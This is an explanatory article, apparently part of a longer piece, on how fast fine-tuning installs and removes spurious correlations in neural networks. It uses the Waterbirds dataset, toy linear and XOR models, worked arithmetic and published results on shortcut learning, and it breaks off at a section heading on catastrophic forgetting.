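# How quickly fine-tuning installs and removes spurious correlations in neural networks

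## What a spurious correlation is and how the speed of learning it is measured

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between some property of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but is not what makes the answer correct. In the standard example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a program can find most of the cows by finding the grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many failures of this kind. Image classifiers recognised cows in a pasture but missed them on a beach, and a pneumonia detector had learned to identify the hospital from a metal token in the X-ray and relied on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

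Grass here is a spurious feature, meaning a property of the input that predicts the label without determining it. The label is the answer attached to a training example. The animal is the core feature, which determines the label and still predicts it when the photographs come from somewhere else. A shortcut is a learned rule that uses the spurious feature instead of the core one. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal version in which every input has a label and a spurious attribute, and the same attribute value occurs with more than one label. Any rule that predicts the label from the attribute alone must then fail on some inputs.

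Engineers often try to correct such a network by training it a little more on better data. How quickly this works, and how that compares with how quickly the network learned the shortcut, depends largely on what one measures.

Ordinary testing does not reveal a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues show why with a toy problem, in which a small three-layer network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always sit in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. On new pictures made the same way the network does very well. Once the shapes can appear anywhere, it drops to random guessing, because the rule it had learned was about location. Shape would have worked too, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All these rules fit the training data equally well, and nothing in the data marks one of them as the intended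 rule. Only a test in which the features come apart can separate them. (What counts as an easy shortcut also depends on the network: a convolutional design, which processes every part of an image in the same way, would have blocked the location rule.)

### Waterbirds

A popular dataset for pulling features apart is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They cut photographed birds out of their surroundings and pasted them onto new ones: ocean or lake for a water background, bamboo or broadleaf forest for a land background. The task is to separate waterbirds (gulls, puffins, mallards and so on) from landbirds. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.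 Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, list the four groups that result:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The counterexamples are the 184 landbirds on water and the only 56 waterbirds on land, whose backgrounds suggest the wrong label. These 240 images make up 5% of the training set and are its only evidence that the background is an unreliable guide to the label.

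Correlation strength, written ρ, is 1 when the background always matches the bird, 0 when it gives no information about the bird, and negative when it tends to indicate the wrong bird. A simple estimate is 1 minus twice the share of counterexamples, which gives 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.90 for Waterbirds. This formula is exact only when both labels and both backgrounds are equally common. Waterbirds has more than three landbirds for every waterbird, so 0.90 is approximate, and the correlation coefficient calculated from the four counts is 0.87.

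### Gradient descent and fine-tuning

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Gradient descent is the usual procedure for setting them. At each step it takes a batch of training examples, computes a loss (a number that grows as the network's answers get worse), works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

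new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate controls the size of the move. Pretraining is a long first round of training on a large, general collection of data. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and is a usually much shorter round on a narrower task. For their Waterbirds experiment, Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50, a standard image network. A network pretrained on everyday photographs can very likely separate forest from sea before training on Waterbirds. If so, fine-tuning only has to connect that distinction to a new label.

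### How a correlation stops holding

A network that has learned the background shortcut may then train on new data in which that correlation fails, which can happen in several ways.

The feature may disappear. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, made a version of Waterbirds with solid gray behind the birds. The background never varies, so ρ is undefined. The feature may also stay in the data but stop predicting the label. Sagawa and colleagues built their validation and test sets this way, with each kind of bird split evenly between land and water, so half the images are counterexamples and ρ is 0. Finally, the feature may predict the opposite label. If 95% of the waterbirds appear on land and 95% of the landbirds appear on water, ρ is −0.90.

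People describe all of these as "the correlation no longer holds". The difference will matter for removal.

### Steps, images, epochs and counterexamples

An optimizer step is one update of the weights. "Examples seen" is the number of images processed during training, including repeats. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. One can also count distinct counterexamples, which are images that contradict the correlation, each counted once no matter how often it is repeated.

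Sagawa and colleagues used batches of 128 images, or 38 steps per epoch. Their standard run lasted 300 epochs, or about 11,400 steps and 1.4 million images, counting repeats. The model had seen all 240 counterexamples by the end of the first epoch, and later epochs only repeated them.

The conversion between these units depends on batch size. Halving the batch size, for example, can raise the number of steps in an epoch from 38 to 75. If the shortcut still takes one epoch to form, learning will seem half as fast when measured in steps but unchanged when measured in epochs. Batch size also affects how evenly the counterexamples arrive. A batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains about six on average, but roughly one batch in five contains no waterbird on land. A batch of 16 contains fewer than one counterexample on average, counting both kinds.

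Differences in learning rate make step counts even harder to compare. In a second set of runs, with a strong penalty on large weights, Sagawa and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001, so that for the same gradient each step moves the weights a hundredth as far. Multiplying the step count by a hundred does not make the runs comparable, because the learning rate seems to affect what a network learns as well as how fast. According to Geirhos and colleagues, large rates favour simple patterns that many examples share, while small rates favour complex patterns and memorisation. A report that a correlation was removed in 500 steps therefore means little unless it also gives the batch size and learning rate.

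### Measuring what the network does

The usual score is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of the accuracies on the four combinations of bird and background. If a network correctly classifies 98% of landbirds on land, 80% of landbirds on water, 60% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water, its worst-group accuracy is 60%. Its average accuracy is 96% if the four groups are weighted by their share of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues do when they report averages. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are such small groups that they barely affect this average, so it can be high even when the network relies on the background.

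The real figures resemble the invented ones. After 300 epochs, Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuned network had an average test accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. After one epoch with the same settings, average accuracy was already 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

The jump from 6.7% to 60.0% may not reflect a change in how much the network relies on backgrounds. The correlation in the training data stayed at 95% while the network went on to fit every training image, including the 240 counterexamples. Worst-group accuracy can be low because the network uses the background, because it has not yet learned much about birds, or because 77% of its training images are labelled "landbird" and it favours the more common label. The measure is also sensitive to the details of training. With the same dataset, the same kind of network and ordinary training, Lu and Ji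 got 11.8% where Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0%. This 48-point gap is larger than the improvement from most of the remedies in Lu and Ji's comparison.

A more direct approach is to change only the spurious feature, such as the background behind a bird, and measure how much the network's output changes. The size of that change is the network's reliance on the feature. If a network gives a gull a 0.90 probability of being a waterbird over the ocean and 0.30 over a forest, its reliance on the background is 0.60 for that gull.

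Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a single number, the spurious score, for an experiment on how few doctored images it takes to plant a correlation. They add a small pattern, such as a square in the corner, to each test image and check whether the network's probability for the target class c goes up:

spurious score = share of test images x with f_c(x + pattern) − f_c(x) > ε

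Here f_c is the predicted probability of class c, and ε is a threshold set to one divided by the number of classes. Handwritten digits have ten classes, so ε is 0.1. Suppose the target class is "zero" and adding the square to five test digits raises the probability of "zero" from 0.02 to 0.45, from 0.01 to 0.08, from 0.10 to 0.22, from 0.03 to 0.04 and from 0.97 to 0.99. Two of the five rises exceed 0.1, so the spurious score is 40%.

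Yang and colleagues count the images whose probability rises by more than a threshold, rather than average the rises, because nobody knows in advance how a network's probabilities scale. The threshold keeps small numerical errors out of the count, and they report similar conclusions with other values. The definition still has two quirks. The last digit in the example was presumably a real zero, so its probability was already too high to rise by 0.1, whatever the network had learned about squares. And on a two-class problem like Waterbirds, the same rule would set ε at 0.5, so a bird whose probability rose from 0.45 to 0.90 would not count.

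### Measuring what the network contains

These scores all measure the network's answers, while a linear probe tests whether the network's internal activations contain information about the background. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. Researchers freeze the network, run images through it, record the activations just before the final layer (2,048 numbers per image in Lu and Ji's ResNet-50) and train a new linear layer to predict the background from them. If the new layer is right on 178 of 200 unseen images, the background is 89% decodable. Guessing would score 50% when land and water are equally common.

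A probe's accuracy can depend on which images are used. On data with the original 95% correlation, a probe could score 95% on background by detecting only the bird. Lu and Ji therefore also run their probes separately within each kind of bird, where the kind of bird gives no information about the background. The probes still decode the background with about 85% accuracy.

Behavioural tests and probes can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same network still has a shortcut. In Lu and Ji's experiments, last-layer retraining (freezing the network and fitting only a new final linear layer on chosen data) raised worst-group accuracy from 11.8% to 81.3%, which suggests that it removed most of the shortcut. But a linear probe recovered the background with 89.3% accuracy from the ordinary network and 88.7% on average across the seven remedies they compared, so by this measure the remedies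 removed almost nothing.

Last-layer retraining freezes the features, so it cannot remove the background information from them. The seven remedies also include group DRO, a training method from Sagawa and colleagues that minimizes the loss of the worst-off group and can change the whole network. It brought worst-group accuracy to 64.0%. But the probe scores had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points across the seven remedies, so group DRO cannot have removed much of the background information either.

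So a network can encode a feature in decodable form without using it, and "removed" is ambiguous unless researchers say whether they tested decodability or use. Lu and Ji's comparison also lacks a baseline for the 89%, which would come from probing the pretrained network before any fine-tuning. If forest and sea were just as decodable then, the 89% reflects pretraining and is not evidence that any of the shortcut remains.

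Lu and Ji's own test is part behavioural test and part probe. They find the direction in the activations that separates the two backgrounds within one kind of bird, amplify each image's component along it, and pass the result to the network's original final layer. In the ordinary network, this raised errors of the kind the shortcut would cause by 35.9 percentage points, while in a network trained from the start on balanced groups, it lowered them by 7.0. Amplifying random directions had almost no effect on worst-group accuracy, so the result is not just damage from altering the activations.

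### Installation time, removal time and savings

Installation time is the number of training steps or examples until reliance first passes a stated threshold. Removal time is the number of steps or examples of new training until reliance falls below a stated threshold. Both times, and the ratio between them, depend on the thresholds chosen.

Suppose reliance on the background is 0.02 at the start of fine-tuning, 0.06 after 10 steps, 0.15 after 20 and 0.34 after 30. Training continues until reliance reaches 0.60, then switches to balanced images. Reliance falls to 0.35 after 50 more steps, 0.18 after 100 and 0.08 after 150. With a threshold of 0.10, installation takes 20 steps and removal takes 150, more than seven times as long. With a threshold of 0.20, they take 30 and 100 steps, so removal takes about three times as long. If the data had switched when reliance was only 0.34, removal would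 probably have looked even quicker.

A definition of removal time has to cover runs that never get below the threshold. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a related quantity, the time an agent needs to recover its performance after its environment changes. Recovery time is zero if performance never dropped far enough to need recovery. Otherwise, it is the time from the change until performance reaches a target after passing its lowest point. An agent that misses the target within the observation window gets the full length of the window as its time and counts as unrecovered. The same rule would suit removal time, provided that reports identify the unrecovered runs. Without that, a shortcut that survives a 1,000-step experiment intact would enter an average as 1,000 steps, the same as one removed at the last step.

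Savings, a term from the psychology of memory, is how much faster something is learned the second time. If a shortcut takes 40 steps to install, falls below the threshold under new training, and then takes 10 steps to reinstall on the old data, the savings are (40 − 10) / 40, or 75%. High savings suggest that a trace of the shortcut survived the removal.

A trace can be invisible in a network's behaviour and still speed up relearning. For example, imagine two tiny networks that each output one feature multiplied by one final weight. On some image, the feature is 1 in network A and 2 in network B, and the final weight is 0 in both. Both output 0, so no test of behaviour on that image can tell them apart. One training step then changes only the final weight, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss that pushes the output upwards with a gradient of size 1. The weight moves in proportion to the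 feature, so it becomes 0.1 in A and 0.2 in B, and the outputs become 0.1 and 0.4. Network B relearned four times as fast because its feature was twice as strong, which doubled both the change in the weight and the effect of that change on the output.

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, prove a general version of this. If two networks give identical outputs on a set of images but their internal features differ in strength or direction, a single gradient step on the final layer can make their outputs differ, by an amount that depends on how far apart the features are. They study machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained network behave as though it had never seen certain examples. Their control is a network retrained from scratch without those examples, and a savings experiment needs the same kind of control. A second round of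 learning might be quick merely because the network has had more training in general, and only a comparison with a network that never had the shortcut can rule that out. In their tests on image classifiers, the larger the mismatch in features, the further the network departed from the retrained one after partial relearning.

The same paper contains something close to a removal time for features. In a toy model with a shortcut, deleting a small part of the data makes a core feature worth learning, and a network retrained without those examples relies on it more than on the shortcut. Dolgova and colleagues start from the network trained on all the data, apply gradient ascent (training that raises the loss on the deleted examples), and ask how long the balance between the two features takes to match the retrained network's. When the shortcut is strong enough, this time approaches the time needed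 to train from scratch.

### Benchmarks

Searches of arXiv found no shared benchmark for removal speed, though one may exist. The benchmarks in common use score the network after training. Bell and colleagues define a benchmark as a dataset and a metric for ranking methods, typically worst-group accuracy on the test set. Their definition does not include time. The survey by Ye and colleagues lists 21 datasets, and all the metrics it lists are forms of accuracy. The more recent *Shortcut to Nowhere* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the subject from categories to continuous quantities, and it also measures how well a model generalises at test time.

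Results from a removal-speed benchmark built on Waterbirds alone might not hold for other datasets. Bell and colleagues found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image dataset. They were comparing final scores, which are easier to compare than speeds. For now, researchers who report a removal time choose their own threshold, batch size, learning rate and starting point, so it is safest to compare speeds within a single paper.

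## The case that spurious features are learned first because they are simple

Many practitioners think that gradient descent learns easy features before hard ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias, and that shortcuts form because the spurious feature is usually the easy one. Because results from different papers are hard to compare, we first illustrate this view with a model small enough to solve by hand.

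### Two features in a linear model

Suppose every label is +1 or −1. The core feature always has the sign of the label, and the spurious feature has that sign in 95% of the examples, so ρ is 0.9. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the products. Let C be the core feature's contribution to the output and S the spurious feature's contribution. An ordinary example with label +1 gets the output C + S, and a counterexample with label +1 gets C − S. Flipping only the spurious feature changes the output by 2S, so S measures how much the model relies on that feature.

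The model trains on squared loss (half the average squared gap between output and label) by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with steps so small that the weights move along a smooth curve. Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The two contributions then obey

dC/dt = k(1 − C − ρS)

dS/dt = q(ρ − S − ρC)

Each bracket is the part of the remaining error that the feature could still correct. The constants k and q are the squared sizes of the core and spurious features in the input. The sizes are squared because a larger feature produces a larger gradient on its weight, and each change in that weight changes the output more.

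With k = 0.01 and q = 1, the spurious feature is ten times the size of the core feature. Both contributions start at 0, so at first C grows at a rate of 0.01 and S at a rate of 0.9, or 90 times as fast.

| Time t | S (spurious) | C (core) | Output on a counterexample labelled +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | −0.56 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.02 | −0.86 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.18 | −0.56 |
| 337 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
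| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The exact solution combines a fast exponential with a time constant of about 1 and a slow one with a time constant of about 531. (A decaying quantity falls to 37% of its starting value in one time constant.) At a learning rate of 0.001, these are roughly 1,000 and 531,000 steps. S passes 0.1 at t = 0.12 and does not drop below 0.1 again until about t = 1,160, nearly 10,000 times as long, so a run that stops early keeps the shortcut. The data never change, and S fades only because the core feature is never wrong, which puts the lowest loss at C = 1 and S = 0.

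The core feature is learned slowly because S, once it has settled, stays close to ρ(1 − C). Substituting this into the first equation gives dC/dt ≈ k(1 − ρ²)(1 − C). Without a spurious feature, the core feature's time constant would be 1/k, or 100. A spurious feature multiplies this by about 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 5.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 50 at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 1 there are no counterexamples, so S never fades, and training ends with C near 0.01 and S near 0.99.

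In this model, accuracy can also be a poor measure of reliance. Accuracy on the counterexamples jumps from 0% to 100% at t = 337 and stays there, even though S is still more than half its peak at the jump.

Here, "simple" only means "large". If the sizes are swapped (k = 1, q = 0.01), the correlation is as strong as before, but S never reaches 0.01. The spurious feature starts faster exactly when qρ > k.

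### A linear shortcut around XOR

Features in real data differ in more than size. Some are hard because the network has to combine several parts of the input to find them, and no linear model can do that. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse the simplest case of this kind. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent on random batches.)

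Each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither value alone gives any information about the label. The third value is the spurious feature. It equals the label except in the counterexamples, which make up a fraction λ of the data (so ρ = 1 − 2λ). The remaining values are noise. The network has two layers. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, sets it to zero if it is negative (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies it by an output weight. Both layers train together on fresh examples at every step.

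Training goes through three phases. In the first, which is very short, each neuron's weight on the third value comes to have the same sign as its output weight. The two then reinforce each other, and the spurious weight grows exponentially in the second phase. The XOR weights also grow by a constant factor per step, but a second, additive push on them is smaller by a factor of √d, so the spurious feature gets a large head start. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is almost always just the third value. In the third phase, which takes up most of the run, the network already classifies the ordinary examples correctly by a wide margin. This makes the spurious weights grow more and more slowly and almost stops the growth of the XOR weights.

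The theorem covers a run of about log(d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. By the end of the run, the network is right on nearly all ordinary examples and wrong on nearly all counterexamples, with probability approaching 1 as d grows. Earlier work showed that a network of this type can learn XOR from about this much data when there is no shortcut. The shortcut is therefore learned first and also prevents the network from learning XOR in the time that would otherwise be enough.

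The result requires a small learning rate, small starting weights, a fairly wide network, and batches much larger than d. The most restrictive condition is that λ must shrink faster than 1/log(d), so counterexamples become vanishingly rare and ρ approaches 1. Only the third phase of the proof uses this condition. The first two phases work for any fixed λ below one half, so the mathematical support for the network learning the spurious feature first holds under much broader conditions than the support for that feature staying dominant.

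For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations but no full theorem. Their standard run uses d = 100, ten neurons, a learning rate of 0.05, starting weights of size 0.01 and batches of 5,000. With λ = 0.1 (ρ = 0.8), it shows the three phases. When they raise λ far enough, the spurious weights rise, peak and then shrink, and several neurons begin to learn XOR around step 500, after 2.5 million examples. With enough counterexamples, the network eventually classifies both groups correctly, but some neurons still carry the shortcut while others carry XOR, a split that Qiu and colleagues had reported in 2024. These are individual runs without error bars, although LaBonte and Muthukumar also report runs with d = 1,000 and up to 100 neurons.

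LaBonte and Muthukumar also solve an idealized version with one neuron, in which the XOR weight w starts small and the spurious weight has already levelled off. The XOR weight catches up after a time

τ = log(√γ / w) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), with γ = log((1 − λ)/λ)

The next table compares this formula, with w = 0.001, to the time at which C overtakes S in the linear model. The two columns have different units, so only their growth can be compared.

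| Counterexamples | ρ | Linear model | One-neuron XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 163 | 18 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 337 | 27 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 1,718 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | about 17,200 | 571 |

Counterexamples affect the early growth of the spurious feature much less than they affect how long it dominates. In both models, the feature's initial speed of growth is proportional to ρ, so raising the share of counterexamples from 0.1% to 10% slows it by only a fifth. The same increase makes the crossing come about 30 times sooner in one model and about 100 times sooner in the other.

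### Gradient starvation

The stalling of the XOR weights is an example of a more general effect called gradient starvation. Tachet des Combes and colleagues named it in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and showed that frequent features slow the learning of rare ones by using up the gradient.

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss under which each example pushes on the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives the right label. In a two-class problem every example starts with a push of 0.5. Now suppose 5% of the examples are counterexamples and the network has learned only the shortcut. The shortcut stops growing when the network gives the right label a probability of 0.95 on ordinary examples and 0.05 on counterexamples. Each ordinary example then pushes with a strength of 0.05 and each counterexample with 0.95.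 On the spurious feature these pushes are opposed and cancel out. On the core feature they add up:

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

That is 19% of the starting value of 0.5, and 5% of the data contributes half of it. The linear model slowed down by the same factor, since 1 − ρ² is also 0.19. The two factors are equal for any ρ, so the slowdown at this point is the same for squared error and cross-entropy.

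Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined the idea by its effect at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the trained network's response to feature 2. They prove that this happens when two features occur together in the data and one is stronger than the other. The proof assumes two classes, cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights (the "neural tangent kernel" regime). The linear model above does not meet this definition, because the spurious feature only delays C, which still ends at 1 whatever the size of that feature.

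Their smallest demonstration uses points in a plane that form two interlocking curves. A two-layer network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. If the points move slightly, just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training did not restore the curved boundary, and neither did any of several standard changes to the regularization, optimizer or architecture.

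Better evidence for the mechanism comes from a test of a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. If the network cannot become very confident, ordinary examples keep contributing to the gradient, which should give the network time to learn the weaker feature. The test used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and the task was to separate blond from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,000 training images showed blond men. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 40.4% with ordinary training to 83.2% with a variant of the penalty. Some of that gain may come from tuning, since the variant has four settings to adjust.

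Pezeshki and colleagues also tested spectral decoupling on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colour. Ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on test data with the colours reversed. Spectral decoupling raised the test accuracy to 68.4%. The network had learned shape, but it had still learned the colours too: on blank images that showed only a reversed colour, it scored 9.4%, exactly like the ordinary network. The 23.7% is hard to interpret as a measure of starvation, though. A quarter of the labels in this dataset are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts only 75% of the training labels, while colour predicts 80% to 90%. Any good statistical method would therefore use colour. Pezeshki and colleagues also acknowledge that their tuning relied on the test environment.

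### The gap between groups early in training

If networks learn the shortcut first, counterexamples should stand out early in training, and by 2020 researchers were already building remedies on this. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) tracked the loss on ordinary examples and on counterexamples separately. On coloured digits and on small photographs with added distortions such as blur or noise, the loss on ordinary examples quickly fell to nearly zero, while the loss on counterexamples rose before it fell. In the linear model, the squared error on a counterexample likewise starts at 1, rises to 3.5 when S peaks, and ends close to 0. A rising loss means the network is becoming more confident in the wrong answer. If it were merely slow to learn unusual examples, its loss on them would be flat.

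Nam and colleagues also ran the necessary control. They kept the correlation the same but swapped the task, so that the network had to name the colour and the digit became the spurious feature. The table gives accuracy on test images in which colour and digit are unrelated.

| Task | Spurious feature | Trained on correlated data | Trained on uncorrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
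| Name the colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Name the object | Distortion | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Name the distortion | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

When the core feature was easy to learn, the damage almost disappeared, and so did the early gap in loss. The two attributes still matched in 99% of the images in the correlated data, so a strong correlation produces a shortcut only if the spurious feature is also easier to learn than the core feature. This is the clearest evidence that simplicity is the reason spurious features are learned first, though it comes from small image classifiers.

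*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) later gave a theoretical account. It studies a wide two-layer network with squared loss, which behaves almost like a linear model in its first steps. During those steps, a core feature's contribution grows with its squared size multiplied by the number of examples in its class. For a spurious feature, the multiplier is the difference between its counts in the two classes. In the Waterbirds training set, water appears behind 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds, a difference of 873, and there are 1,113 waterbirds in all. By this formula, water contributes more than the waterbird in the first steps if its squared size is more than about 1.3 times as large.

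The same analysis implies that if the spurious feature is large and strongly correlated with the label, the network's outputs separate ordinary examples from counterexamples almost from the start. In an experiment on Colored MNIST with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, the output depended almost entirely on colour up to the second epoch. A further theorem shows that if the spurious feature is much less noisy for its size than the core feature, the core feature contributes almost nothing to the output on ordinary examples, even after the first linear stage of learning. Like LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, this one assumes that counterexamples make up a vanishing share of the data.

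### The objection that there is no single order

These results suggest that each feature has a fixed difficulty and that networks learn the easy ones first. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) gives the fullest case against this view. It derives an exact solution for how a linear classifier trains on inputs with very many dimensions. The data form two clusters, each with its own rule for assigning labels. Cluster membership can be a spurious feature, because one cluster may contain more positive labels than the other.

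When both clusters follow the same rule, the classifier learns the spurious feature first, as in the usual account. It aligns with the direction that separates the clusters on a timescale of 1/(η(v + Δ)), where v is the squared distance of each cluster from the centre and Δ is the variance within a cluster. It then learns the true rule on a timescale of 1/(ηΔ). In Jain and colleagues' example, η is 0.5, v is 16 and Δ is 0.1, so the times are about 0.12 and 20 (in units of examples seen divided by input dimension). Although the spurious direction classifies 90% of the examples correctly, the classifier eventually abandons it almost completely. Jain and colleagues therefore call the effect transient, but the true rule takes about 160 times as long to learn as the spurious one, so many practical runs would stop before the effect fades.

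The classifier may not learn in a fixed order when the clusters differ. In another example, cluster A holds 75% of the data and has a variance of 0.1, while cluster B holds 25% and has a variance of 0.5. Their rules for assigning labels are similar but not identical. The classifier does better on A at first, because A is larger and its labels are more lopsided, so a crude rule based on cluster membership works well there. It then does better on B, where the higher variance produces larger gradients. It finally does better on A again, because long-run performance depends on a cluster's share of the data multiplied by its standard deviation, which is 0.24 for A and 0.18 for B. The timescales of the three phases are roughly 0.3, 84 and 167.

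If that is right, which groups of examples are easy can change during training. The group that appears disadvantaged at t = 1 could differ from the one at t = 50. Remedies like that of Nam and colleagues use early errors to choose which examples to upweight, and Jain and colleagues warn that the changing preference could lead them to upweight the wrong ones.

The reversals also occur outside the solvable model. Jain and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 200 hidden units to detect whether handwritten digits had been rotated, with digits 0 to 4 in one group and 5 to 9 in the other. By varying brightness, group size and the balance of labels, they produced one or two reversals in results averaged over 100 runs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the network learned a brighter group faster at first, but a larger, dimmer group later overtook it. A group's share of the data made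 almost no difference until late in training.

The original claim about shortcuts still holds, since the spurious direction comes first in every example where the clusters are far apart. The reversals are in which group gets the better accuracy, and accuracy can change without a matching change in reliance, as in the linear model. But the objection does refute the stronger claim that a single ranking of features by simplicity holds for a whole run.

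### Predictive features and available features

Another difficulty is that "simple" covers several properties. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity from its availability, which the word tends to merge. Predictivity is how often the feature points to the right label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input, which may depend on the feature's size, how often the input repeats it, or how many nonlinear steps the network needs to recover it.

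In their synthetic data, the core feature is right 90% of the time. They vary how often the spurious feature is right and how much larger it is than the core feature. Even an ideal classifier would give some weight to a second informative feature, so they define shortcut bias as the network's use of the spurious feature minus the ideal classifier's. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks favoured the larger one. When the spurious feature was 64 times the size of the core feature, they favoured it even though it was right only 85% of the time. Deeper networks had more of this bias. Linear models had almost none, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

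That last result is consistent with the linear model at the beginning, in which a feature's size determines how long the shortcut lasts but not where training finishes. Hermann and colleagues score trained networks, so their experiments are not direct evidence of the order of learning. The experiments do suggest that in nonlinear networks a difference in availability also affects the final result. The paper supports this with an approximate calculation for very wide two-layer networks, in which linear networks are unbiased and ReLU networks favour the larger of two equally predictive features.

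Hermann and colleagues found similar effects in images. When a ResNet-18 network classified pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label, it relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. On images drawn from Waterbirds, the network was much more sensitive to the background than the background's predictivity justified. Accuracy on birds with misleading backgrounds rose when the researchers enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or took the colour out of it. These changes leave the correlation alone and change only availability, so they experimentally test the "simplicity" explanation in realistic images. The effect also appeared in networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and these networks are more relevant to fine-tuning.

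### When "first" holds and when it fails

Several of these analyses arrive at nearly the same condition for the opening stage of training. In the linear model, the spurious feature starts faster if qρ > k, where q is its availability, ρ is its correlation with the label, and k is the availability of a core feature that is always right. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a version for very wide networks in which the spurious feature's strength multiplied by 2α − 1 must exceed the core feature's strength, where α is the share of ordinary examples and 2α − 1 is therefore ρ. To lead, the spurious feature must be more than about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature with 5% counterexamples, and more than five times as strong with 40%.

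The spurious feature is not learned first when the core feature is more available, as when Nam and colleagues trained a network to predict colour instead of digit, or when the spurious correlation is too weak for the feature's greater strength to compensate. Even when the spurious feature is learned first, a fixed share of counterexamples may eventually lead the network to rely on the core feature instead. The theorems of LaBonte and Muthukumar and of Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, in which reliance on the spurious feature is permanent, require counterexamples to become vanishingly rare.

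The condition is much less useful for real photographs because there is no agreed way to measure the strength of a background or a bird. Fazla and Hashemi leave strength undefined and treat it as an unknown number. In a suggestive test on Waterbirds, they cut images of landbirds on land into bird and background, showed each part separately to a ResNet-50 during training, and found that the output for the background settled much faster. The output for the bird may have lagged partly because a bird without its surroundings is an unfamiliar kind of picture. But if learning speed is the only evidence of a feature's strength, the claim that the network learns strong features first is true by definition.

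Experiments that set the size or brightness of a feature in advance avoid this circularity. Fine-tuning experiments might also avoid it by probing the pretrained network to predict which feature will be learned first. Hermann and Lampinen, cited by Hermann and colleagues, found that when two features are equally predictive, a network typically favours the one a linear probe could read more easily before training. For a bird classifier, the order could depend on the pretraining data. A network that had already learned to separate gulls from sparrows might learn to rely on the bird first.

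## The case that removal is quick because little has changed inside the network

Researchers who expect removal to be quick argue that fine-tuning mostly changes how a network uses features it already has, so a little training on data without the correlation should reverse the change.

The linear model from the previous section fits this picture up to a point. Its spurious feature is large and produces large gradients, whether its contribution S has to grow or shrink. Suppose the training data become balanced (ρ = 0) at t = 6, when S is 0.88. The equation for S is then dS/dt = −qS, and with q = 1, S halves in 0.69 units of time. During installation, S took 0.67 units to reach the same level of 0.44. On the original data it would have stayed above 0.44 until about t = 375. (With a threshold of 0.1, removal takes 2.2 units and installation 0.12, because both curves are steep at the start and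 flatten later.)

The core feature's contribution C gains much less from the switch. When S has fallen to 0.1, C is only 0.04, and it needs about 67 units to reach 0.5. The model therefore loses its shortcut long before it has learned much to replace it. The same would happen in a real network unless it already contained the core feature, so much of the case for quick removal depends on what the network contains before the new training starts.

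### Catastrophic forgetting

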